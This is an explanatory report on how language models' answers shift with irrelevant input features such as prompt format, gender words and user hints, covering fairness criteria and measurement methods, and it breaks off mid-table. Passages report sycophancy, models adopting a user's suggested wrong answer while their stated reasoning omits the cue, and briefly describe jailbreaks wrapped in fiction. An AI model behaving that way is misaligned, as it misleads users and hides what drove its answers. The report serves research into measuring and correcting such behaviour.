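# Sensitivity of language models to irrelevant input features, and how well it can be corrected at test time

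## What a spurious feature is and how a language model comes to use one

Large language models often change an answer because of something in the input that has no bearing on the question, such as a colon in place of a dash, the order of the options in a multiple-choice test, a remark by the user about which answer seems right, or the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers call a property of the input a spurious feature if it should not affect the answer to the task at hand but may do so. The label depends on the task. A comma is irrelevant to whether a film review is favourable, but it matters when someone asks for a proofread.

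### Two examples and the terms they need

Suppose a model reads a short biography and must decide whether the person is a nurse or a surgeon. The biographies for this task come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019), which collected 397,340 of them online, covering 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) later tested language models on the nurse-or-surgeon version. Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning a personal characteristic, like race, on which a decision should not depend.

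A spurious feature can still be informative, and gender does help with the guess. Women made up only 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, so a classifier that leans towards "nurse" when the text contains "she" will often be right. It will also miss more of the women who are surgeons. The simplest of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified.

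The other example is a multiple-choice question that the user prefaces with "I believe the answer is B", without giving a reason. That line is a cue, text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user had suggested it than when nobody had. This tendency to shift towards the user's view is usually called sycophancy.

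Both questions reach the model inside a prompt, and every prompt has a format, which is its layout (separators, capitals, spacing, option labels) rather than its content. For the same task, one developer might write "Biography:" and "Answer:" on a single line while another puts "BIOGRAPHY" and "ANSWER" on separate lines, and the options might be labeled (A) and (B) or 1 and 2.

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers compare a counterfactual pair: two inputs that differ only in the feature under test and in whatever that feature causes. This is easy with the cue, since one can send the same question with and without the line, but much harder with gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", and between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. They warn that this shows what the classifier would predict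 if the biography had used the other gender's words, not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender. Someone of the other gender might have chosen another specialism or described the same career differently. When they deleted the names and gendered words, a classifier could still guess the person's gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, on data where chance was 50%.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

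A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula, here with $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ for its score:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

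$K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If "surgeon" scores 2, "nurse" scores 1 and every other token scores far lower, "surgeon" has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the likeliest token. It is what a temperature of zero stands for. It makes answers steadier, and it also hides a good deal. If changing "he" to "she" lowers the probability of "surgeon" from 95% to 55%, the greedy answer stays the same. If it lowers the probability from 51% to 49%, the answer flips. (A flip, in what follows, is a change in the answer to one particular question when only a spurious feature changes.)

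Some recent commercial models do not let users control the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this for GPT-5, and according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

A prompt usually has several parts. A system message is text that an application's developer places before the user's input, typically to set the model's role and rules. Few-shot examples are solved cases that the developer places before the new one, such as three biographies with their occupations filled in. The model picks up the pattern from these examples without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

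Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may not mention what influenced the answer. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 responses that followed a bias and found that, for most kinds of bias, the reasoning never mentioned it. Developers can often control how much a model reasons through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists five levels for that model, from "low" to "max".

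A language model turns a prompt into probabilities through activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token and passes on. Someone with access to the network can read and overwrite them while the model runs. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights, by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A variant that takes less computation, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to give $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

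### Noise, ambiguity and attack

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can produce "nurse" in one run and "surgeon" in the next. A changed answer is therefore not always evidence of a spurious feature.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The company's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the results vary slightly with batch size. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 completions were identical. These numerical differences hardly affect a token whose probability is near 0 or 1, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found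 that they matter for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

In open-ended work, the noise can be very large. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the same 1,000 customer comments into themes, ten times for each of three questions. They matched themes that meant the same thing and scored each pair of runs from 0 (every theme has a match) to 1 (none has). The average score was 0.765. Someone who changed a comma between two such runs might mistake this noise for an effect of the comma.

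So a test of sensitivity has to run each version of the prompt several times and check whether the answers vary more between versions than between repeats. *ReJump* (2025) does this by dividing the standard deviation across wordings by the standard deviation across random seeds (the starting values for the random draws). A ratio near 1 means that rewording the prompt varies the results about as much as changing the seed does. Answers can also be stable across repeats and still depend on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that, in a gene-ranking task, prompts each gave highly stable answers over repeated runs, but two similar wordings led some models to pick very different genes.

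In that case, though, one prompt stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so part of the difference may come from the models following the prompts. This is the problem of ambiguity. "She has spent ten years in the operating theatre" fits a theatre nurse and a surgeon equally well, so an even split of probability between the two is correct. More information or a clarifying question to the user would help. But if the even split turns into "surgeon" whenever the sentence begins with "He", the pronoun is causing the change, and ambiguity does not excuse it. A small influence most easily changes the answer when the model is undecided.

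A jailbreak is text written to get a model to break its own rules, for example by wrapping a request for bomb-making instructions in a piece of fiction. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks and sycophancy as one training problem, because in both an irrelevant wrapper changes what the model does with the request inside it. The remedies overlap, but an attacker looks for the worst possible input and tries again after every fix, while a user who writes "I believe the answer is B" is mostly just thinking aloud. This report is about users who are not attacking the model, and it discusses jailbreaks only where a method covers both.

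### How training data teach a model to rely on the wrong feature

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its predictions fit the examples better, and the model can come to use any feature that improves the fit, even one unrelated to the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when they stand on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so detecting grass worked nearly as well as detecting cows. Counter-examples would correct this, but training sets often contain too few. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted them in a large training set for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The crude rule that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first gave the right label in 2,158 of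 the cases where it applied and the wrong one in 261. About half of those 261 contained a negation, which a model could learn to treat as a separate exception. An ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem, because its examples come from the same source and contain the same correlation. A biography classifier trained on few examples of female surgeons has much the same problem.

### History: from text classifiers to prompts, 2018 to 2023

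The ideas and much of the vocabulary in this area come from work on models that are long superseded. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked at the same sentence-pair task and hid the first sentence of each pair. A simple classifier still got 67% of the labels right on one standard dataset, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. The classifier could pick up on word choice, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use "nobody" or "never" when asked for a contradiction. A year later, McCoy and colleagues built a test from cases where word overlap misleads, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that had done well on the usual test mostly scored below 10% on these cases, where guessing would have given 50%. Geirhos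 and colleagues then grouped such failures, in text and in images, under the name "shortcut learning".

Those classifiers were each trained for one task, and the fault lay in that task's data. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a prompt, but the prompt became a new source of error. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Reordering the four examples moved its accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the format, using formats an ordinary user might plausibly choose. They found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points.

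In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern but only 40% in a pattern borrowed from another area. When they replaced key words with their opposites and kept the pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. They had planted the correlation on purpose, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary models, but they found similar signs in GPT-4o using a test derived from this experiment. According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the reason a particular rewording changes a particular answer is still poorly understood.

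### Test-time and training-time methods

Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce the influence of a spurious feature or protected attribute. These procedures differ mainly in when they act. A test-time method works while the model is in use, without a separate training run beforehand. For example, one might tell the model to ignore gender, remove the gendered words from the biography, or ask the question in several formats and take the majority answer. A training-time method changes the model's weights before anyone uses it, for example by fine-tuning the model to give the same answer to the multiple-choice question with and without the user's guess.

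Sadrieh (2026) points out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that users must repeat a test-time correction for every new task, prompt or input, and that the sensitivity returns when they stop applying it. Training requires access to the weights, which companies withhold from outside users of closed models. Cotta and Maddison add that only a few well-funded companies can even fine-tune a frontier model. Most people who use such models can therefore use only test-time methods.

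As a partial exception, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but the company providing such a service decides which models customers may train and how. Closed access also limits what users can do at test time. A user who sees only the model's text cannot adjust its activations, and can adjust its token probabilities only if the company discloses them. The user can always change the prompt, or ask several times and combine the answers.

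## Deciding what the answer should not depend on

To correct for spurious features, one must first decide what the answer may depend on. Many attempts skip this step and add a line such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased" to the prompt. As Cotta and Maddison point out, this leaves the definition of bias to the model. The result also can't be checked, because nobody has said what the correction should achieve.

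The simplest explicit requirement is a list. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, divide the features of a case into relevant ones, such as qualifications and evidence, and irrelevant ones, such as names, race, phrasing and the source of a claim. They then require

$$f(x) = f(O_z(x))$$

for every edit $O_z$ that changes only irrelevant features of the case $x$, where $f$ is the model's decision. The formula is easy to apply once the list exists, but the list can be contested. Few people would object to finding race on it in a hiring decision. The source of a claim is another matter, since a reader might reasonably trust one institution's study more than another's.

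### The same answer for each person, or the same answers overall

A second decision is how strict to be. Cotta and Maddison's paper, a 2024 preprint that Cotta and Maddison published in a journal in 2025, sets out three versions of the requirement. Let $Z$ be the feature, for example gender, and let $\hat{Y}(z)$ be the answer the model would give about a person if $Z$ had the value $z$. Counterfactual invariance is the strictest version. Each individual must get the same answer under every value:

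$$\hat{Y}(z) = \hat{Y}(z') \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Intervention invariance asks only that the answers have the same distribution. If an experimenter could assign the feature at random, each answer $y$ would have to be equally common under every value:

$$P(\hat{Y}(z) = y) = P(\hat{Y}(z') = y)$$

Stratified invariance lies between the two. It groups people by some extra information $S$, the stratifying variable, and requires equal distributions within each group. If $P_s$ stands for probabilities among the people whose $S$ has the value $s$, then for every $s$:

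$$P_s(\hat{Y}(z) = y) = P_s(\hat{Y}(z') = y)$$

Four people are enough to show the difference. Let 1 stand for "surgeon" and 0 for "nurse".

| Person | Answer if $Z = 0$ | Answer if $Z = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Half the answers are "surgeon" in both columns, so the model satisfies intervention invariance. But the answers for B and C both flip, which violates counterfactual invariance. Grouping A with B and C with D reveals this, because the rate of "surgeon" answers falls from 100% to 50% in one group and rises from 0% to 50% in the other. If A is grouped with D and B with C, the flips in B and C cancel out and every rate stays at 50%.

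Stratified invariance is the same as intervention invariance when everyone is in a single group, and the same as counterfactual invariance when $S$ contains everything that could make two people's answers differ. It always implies intervention invariance, since rates that match in every group also match on average.

The rates can be equal even when far more than two answers in four flip. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, describe a case in which a hidden coin toss decides whether a person's answer equals the feature or its opposite. Half the answers are then 1 under either value of the feature, yet every person's answer flips when the feature changes. Their analysis implies that if a share $p$ of the answers is 1 under both values, the share of people who flip can be anything from zero to twice the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. If 10% of applicants get a "yes"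 under each value, at most 20% can flip, but if 50% do, every applicant could flip.

One reason to settle for less than counterfactual invariance is that it is often unattainable. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that the feature influences. If gender influences everything in a biography, from the choice of specialism to the wording, a counterfactually invariant predictor must give everyone the same answer.

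Cotta and Maddison give another reason, which concerns test-time methods. Under suitable assumptions, replacing the feature with a random value and asking the model again guarantees stratified invariance, the goal of their method, out-of-context prompting. It does not guarantee that an individual gets the same answer, because the rewritten text can vary in other ways.

These definitions assume that answers are easy to compare, but two pieces of career advice can differ in every sentence and still recommend the same thing. For such cases, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, apply the requirement to a response's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone instead of its wording, and require the distributions of these features to be approximately equal. They add that no general procedure extracts these features from free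 text, so their training method instead uses scores from a reward model, a second model trained to rate responses.

### Testing the requirement on ordinary data

We can measure how much a model depends on a cue or a prompt format by changing it and counting how often the answer changes. But a real person has only one gender and wrote only one biography, so there is no other version to compare. Comparing the model's answers for women with its answers for men doesn't show whether it uses gender either. If a larger share of the women in a dataset are nurses, a model that didn't use gender would still answer "nurse" more often for women.

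The remedy is to compare like with like. An adjustment set is information $S$ such that, among cases that share the same $S$, the value of the feature is as good as random. Formally, it has to meet two conditions:

$$\{\hat{Y}(z)\}_{z} \perp Z \mid S \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 < P(Z = z \mid S = s) < 1$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Under the first condition, once $S$ is known, a person's actual gender gives no further information about how the model would have answered under either gender. The second condition requires both genders to appear in every group so that the two can be compared.

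For the biographies, Cotta and Maddison take the person's true occupation as $S$, so they compare female surgeons with male surgeons, and female nurses with male nurses. This assumes that the biographies of women and men in the same occupation come from similar sources. If the female surgeons' biographies came from a different website with a different house style, the comparison would mix the effect of the website with the effect of gender.

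Given an adjustment set, a simple test is available. Cotta and Maddison's Lemma 1 states that the answers satisfy stratified invariance if and only if

$$\hat{Y} \perp Z \mid S$$

In other words, within each group the model's actual answers must be unrelated to the feature. The proof is short. Because the feature is as good as random within a group,

$$P_s(\hat{Y}(z) = y) = P_s(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = z)$$

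The left side describes what the model would have answered, which nobody can observe for a whole population, but the right side is a rate we can count. If either side is the same for every $z$, so is the other.

With enough data, this test finds every violation and raises no false alarms. If $S$ is not an adjustment set, the test can miss violations and raise false alarms. Suppose someone compares all women with all men, without grouping by occupation. A model that ignores gender will fail the test because the two groups differ in occupation, while a model that pushes women towards "surgeon" by just enough to offset that difference will pass.

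Which variable to use depends on how the data arose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, a 2021 paper on the same problem in text classification, found that the right test depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A person's occupation shapes the biography, so occupation is a sensible $S$. With product reviews, the text leads other shoppers to rate a review helpful. Cotta and Maddison assume that a hidden common cause links helpfulness to the reviewer's mood, in which case no grouping is needed. For online comments, they group by whether the comment is toxic, because they assume the dataset over-represents toxic comments about minorities. The user has to supply and defend these assumptions, because the data cannot confirm any of them.

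The true occupation is available when testing a model on labelled data, but not when correcting its predictions in use, because the occupation is what the model has to predict. In such cases, Cotta and Maddison have the model guess $S$, and the guarantee then covers groups defined by the guessed values rather than the true ones.

### Putting a number on the violation

For yes-or-no answers, Cotta and Maddison measure the violation with the stratified invariance bias, or SI-bias, which is the largest gap found in any group:

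$$\text{SI-bias} = \max_{s,\, z,\, z'} \left| P_s(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = z) - P_s(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Z = z') \right|$$

Suppose a model answers "surgeon" at these rates:

| True occupation | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Nurse | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The SI-bias is 0.12. Because the formula takes the maximum, good results for nurses cannot offset bad ones for surgeons. The SI-bias does not show the direction of the gap, so the table is still useful for that.

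On the real nurse-or-surgeon task, with no correction, Cotta and Maddison measured an SI-bias of 0.160 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.104 for GPT-4 Turbo. They used 200 biographies balanced by gender and occupation, so they estimated each of the four rates from only about 50. With samples this small, a model that on average answered "surgeon" for 90% of surgeons and 10% of nurses, regardless of gender, would still score 0.10 or more in about a quarter of tests, but 0.16 or more in only about one in forty. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is therefore weak evidence of any violation.

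Two older definitions of fairness turn out to be special cases. Demographic parity requires the model to give each answer equally often to every group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = z) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = z')$$

This is the Lemma 1 test when no grouping is needed. Equalized odds requires the same thing among people with the same true label, so it is the test with $S$ equal to the label.

Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. Imagine a sample of surgeons and nurses in which 15% of the women and 60% of the men are surgeons, and a model that answers "surgeon" for 90% of surgeons and 10% of nurses of either gender. The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it calls 22% of the women and 58% of the men surgeons, which is a large violation of demographic parity. The choice between the two criteria depends on the user's aim, which no statistical test can settle. Someone who wants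 accurate labels for existing biographies will probably prefer equalized odds, but someone deciding who should be offered surgical training may think that the 15% itself results from unfair treatment and that a model should not perpetuate it.

### The dispute over counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced the strict, individual version of the requirement to the fairness literature. It defines a decision as fair to a person if the decision would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, taking into account everything that follows from the change. Fawkes and Evans show that this definition is equivalent to counterfactual invariance for a predictor.

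Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. In their argument, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity because it relies on hidden traits that are independent of the protected attribute, so averaging its decisions over people gives every group the same distribution. For the converse, they start with any predictor that satisfies parity, call its output a "hidden trait", and build a second predictor that repeats the trait. Changing a person's group while holding this trait fixed does not change the second predictor's output, so that predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

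In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva replied that calling a number a hidden trait does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is a predictor that scores people by their standing within their own group:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

Here $X$ might be a test result, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation in group $A$. If the results follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, and parity holds. But someone in the top tenth of one group would also have been in the top tenth of the other only if the two results that person could have had are perfectly correlated. We cannot determine this correlation from the data, because nobody belongs to both groups.

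Silva has the stronger argument, although the two sides differ less in their mathematics than in their titles. Rosenblatt and Witter say they are free to choose the causal model, and they acknowledge an earlier result that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. But a person affected by a decision cares about its actual causes, not causes chosen to make the proof work. The table above gives an example of parity without counterfactual fairness, since the rates match but the decisions for two of the four people still flip.

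Inferring parity from counterfactual fairness is sounder, within limits. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the inference holds for a model of university admissions in which no hidden factor influences both sex and the decision, but Silva shows causal structures in which it can fail. So in the simple cases, failing a parity test can rule out counterfactual fairness, though passing one cannot establish it.

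### When the answer should change

So far the requirement itself has gone unquestioned. Yet a spurious feature can carry real information, and an invariant answer throws it away. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula for how much, assuming that gender shows only in names and pronouns and that the model has learned the training data perfectly. In terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "surgeon" divided by that of "nurse"), the model's prediction is

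$$\text{log-odds from the job content} + \log \frac{P(\text{gender} \mid \text{surgeon})}{P(\text{gender} \mid \text{nurse})}$$

Suppose women make up 15% of the surgeons and 90% of the nurses in the training data. For a biography whose content fits both jobs equally well, the model will put the probability of "surgeon" at 14% for a woman and 89% for a man. The invariant answer is 50% for both. It is less accurate on data like the training data, but its accuracy stays the same if the link between gender and occupation changes. Matton and colleagues define a predictor as invariant if its error does not depend on how the feature and the label are correlated. The extra accuracy is therefore worth giving up when the correlation is unstable or when using it would be unjust.

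Medicine has cases where neither reason applies. A patient's sex changes which diseases are possible and how likely others are, and a model that ignored it would give worse advice. Invariance is therefore the right requirement only for a chosen set of cases. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 patient descriptions for which clinical guidelines call for the same initial diagnostic steps in men and women. Four models still gave men and women lists of likely diagnoses that differed in content for 58% to 78% of the descriptions. Some of this difference is sampling noise, which the study did not measure by comparing lists for patients of the same sex. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that answers to paired questions about different kinds of patient should be the same in 91%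 of cases, so requiring the same answer in every case would be wrong for the other 9%.

The law also distinguishes between groups of people. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) mention that compulsory military service in the United States applies to men and not to women. One of their questions asks whether a shop that bans headwear may stop a job applicant from wearing a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on two popular tests of that kind but rarely above 0.75 on theirs, where guessing gives 0.33. Prompts telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising legitimate differences, and even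 reversed correct factual answers, for instance about whether women are over-represented in an occupation.

Newer models have a similar weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, on Wang and colleagues' questions about values. They suggest that models often detect the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Asking the model whether the situation warrants a distinction before asking for its decision gave the best recognition of warranted differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But even supplying the correct answer to the first question sometimes failed to improve the final decision, or made it worse.

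Some of the "correct" answers in these tests are disputable. One question asks whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black American university and college teachers, and the correct answer is listed as "yes". People who oppose affirmative action would score it the other way. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick the tests that match their own values.

Demir and colleagues label each pair of prompts before any training. They worked with domain experts to write a policy for sorting about 2,500 pairs that differ only in race or gender. A pair is "invariant" if both versions should get the same response, "dependent" if a good response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either would do. Anyone who labels a pair "dependent" has to name the specific content that should differ, which guards against vague appeals to relevance. Demir and colleagues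 describe the labels as contestable and are withholding their scoring rubrics for that reason, though the written labels still give critics specific judgments to dispute.

### Hints that may be right

A user's hint, such as "I believe the answer is B", can be weak evidence, because users who offer one are sometimes right. Bayes' rule determines how much the hint should shift the model's probabilities. Suppose a question has four options, and users who offer a guess are right 60% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other three. If the model puts 50% on A, 30% on B and 10% on each of the others, a hint for B should raise B to 66%, and the answer should change. If the model starts with 95% on A and 3% on B, the same hint should raise B only to 12%. If users do no better than chance, the hint should have no effect.

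The answer should stay completely unchanged only in that last case, or where the task calls for the model's independent judgement, as in marking an exam. Otherwise it should move in proportion to the evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) add in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one should judge such a change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A model that abandons a well-founded answer because of a bare assertion has made a mistake even if the assertion is true.

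By this standard, the source of a claim is not always irrelevant. Basu and Chakraborty count it as an error when a model changes an investment recommendation because the analysis comes from a retail investor's blog instead of a leading bank's top analyst. That is reasonable if the financial figures are identical and complete, but the source is part of the evidence if the reader has to take some of the analysis on trust.

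Shapira and colleagues also found that resistance to users and openness to evidence tend to trade off. They gave models questions along with a suggested answer, which was wrong for half of the questions and right for the other half, where the model had initially been mistaken. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. System prompts meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of a similar problem. A requirement for hints should therefore specify both how little the answer should change when the hint has no support and how much it should change when the support is good.

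## Measuring how much irrelevant features change the answers

The SI-bias measures the influence of a protected attribute such as gender. For prompt formats, cues and irrelevant text, which an experimenter can change directly, a sound measurement takes five steps:

1. Build variants of each input that differ only in the feature under test. Fix the rule for choosing them in advance, so that nobody can pick out the worst ones afterwards.
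2. Run each variant several times.
3. Score the answers with a method that recognises a correct answer in whatever form the variant leads the model to give it.
4. Compare the differences between variants with the differences between repeats of the same variant.
5. Report the change in average accuracy and also how many individual answers changed.

Without the fourth step, noise can look like a large effect. A model might get a question right in 12 of 20 runs with one format and in 9 of 20 with another, a gap of 15 percentage points. But two batches of 20 runs with the same format will often differ by that much when the model is right about half the time.

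The fifth step is necessary because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in an average. Two formats can both give 80% accuracy but produce different results on 20% of the questions.

### Spread across prompt formats

The 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues is still the standard example of how to build prompt variants, although the models it tested are now only of historical interest. They wrote a small grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Each field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Further rules join fields and number the options. The rules vary the capitals, separators, spacing and option labels but never the words, so all the formats mean the same thing. They also exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as one with a line break inside each field but none between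 fields.

The measure of sensitivity is the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst across a set of formats. If $m(p_i, D)$ is the accuracy with format $p_i$ on dataset $D$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Sclar and colleagues drew ten random formats for each of 53 tasks. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the 76-point difference mentioned earlier occurred with Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In one of their examples, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The choice of format could also change which model looked better. If either Llama-2-13B or the larger Llama-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least two points in another.

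The spread measured over ten formats is a lower bound, because adding formats can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would add at least five points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. Running hundreds of formats on every question takes a lot of compute, so they borrowed a method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of many slot machines without spending too many coins on the others.

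The program FormatSpread keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format. If a format has given $S$ correct answers in $N$ attempts, the distribution is $\text{Beta}(\alpha + S,\ \beta + N - S)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ encode a starting guess. In each round, the program draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the tests, but a format with few tests has a wide distribution and sometimes gets the highest draw. The program uses half of its tests to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, for which it tests the format with the lowest draw instead. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers in total, the estimate came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of answers evenly among the formats gave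 errors of up to four points.

Using this search, they found a median spread of 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with maxima of 87.6 and 56.2.

Spread is easy to understand, but it depends only on the two most extreme formats, so noise inflates it. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 80% and each were tested on its own set of 100 questions, the average spread would be about 12 points, even though the format had no effect. Sclar and colleagues reduced this problem by testing every format on the same questions, up to 1,000 per task. A reported spread means little without the number of formats and questions used to measure it. The standard deviation across formats is less sensitive to both numbers, and several later studies report it instead of spread or alongside it.

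### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Two common ways to score a model's answers automatically are text matching, which checks whether the answer the model writes matches the expected one, and probability ranking, which takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Sclar and colleagues tried both and found that changing a single element of the format, such as one separator, shifted accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases with text matching but only 11% with probability ranking.

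Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They had GPT-4o rewrite prompts into 12 templates that differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer, and ran seven models on six benchmarks. They scored the results in two ways. The first followed common practice, which for multiple-choice questions meant probability ranking. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the correct answer and the full response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

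On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 with ranking ran from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The order of the models also varied less from template to template with the judge. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in reverse order. Its average over all pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

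One of the templates, which tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, suggests how this can happen. A model that follows the instruction will start with "I", so A, B, C and D are all unlikely first tokens. If the scorer compares their probabilities as the first token, their ranking may have little to do with the answer the model would have gone on to write.

The improvement varied by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The mathematics benchmark MATH left almost no room for improvement, because its usual scoring program already recognises equivalent formulas, and the program's rank correlation of 0.96 matched the judge's. A rule-based scorer can therefore work well if its rules are flexible enough. Hua and colleagues also tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B,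 and its standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02 with the judge. Some of the sensitivity found in 2023 was therefore probably an artefact too, though they did not rerun the tasks or formats of Sclar and colleagues.

In a study mainly about correction methods, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They ran eight open models on 52 tasks, and for all eight the answers that the model wrote out varied more with the format than the answers they obtained by probability ranking. They recommend ranking wherever possible. Both studies included the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, so the contrast is easy to see in the standard deviation of its accuracy:

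| Study | Answers written by the model | Probability ranking |
|---|---|---|
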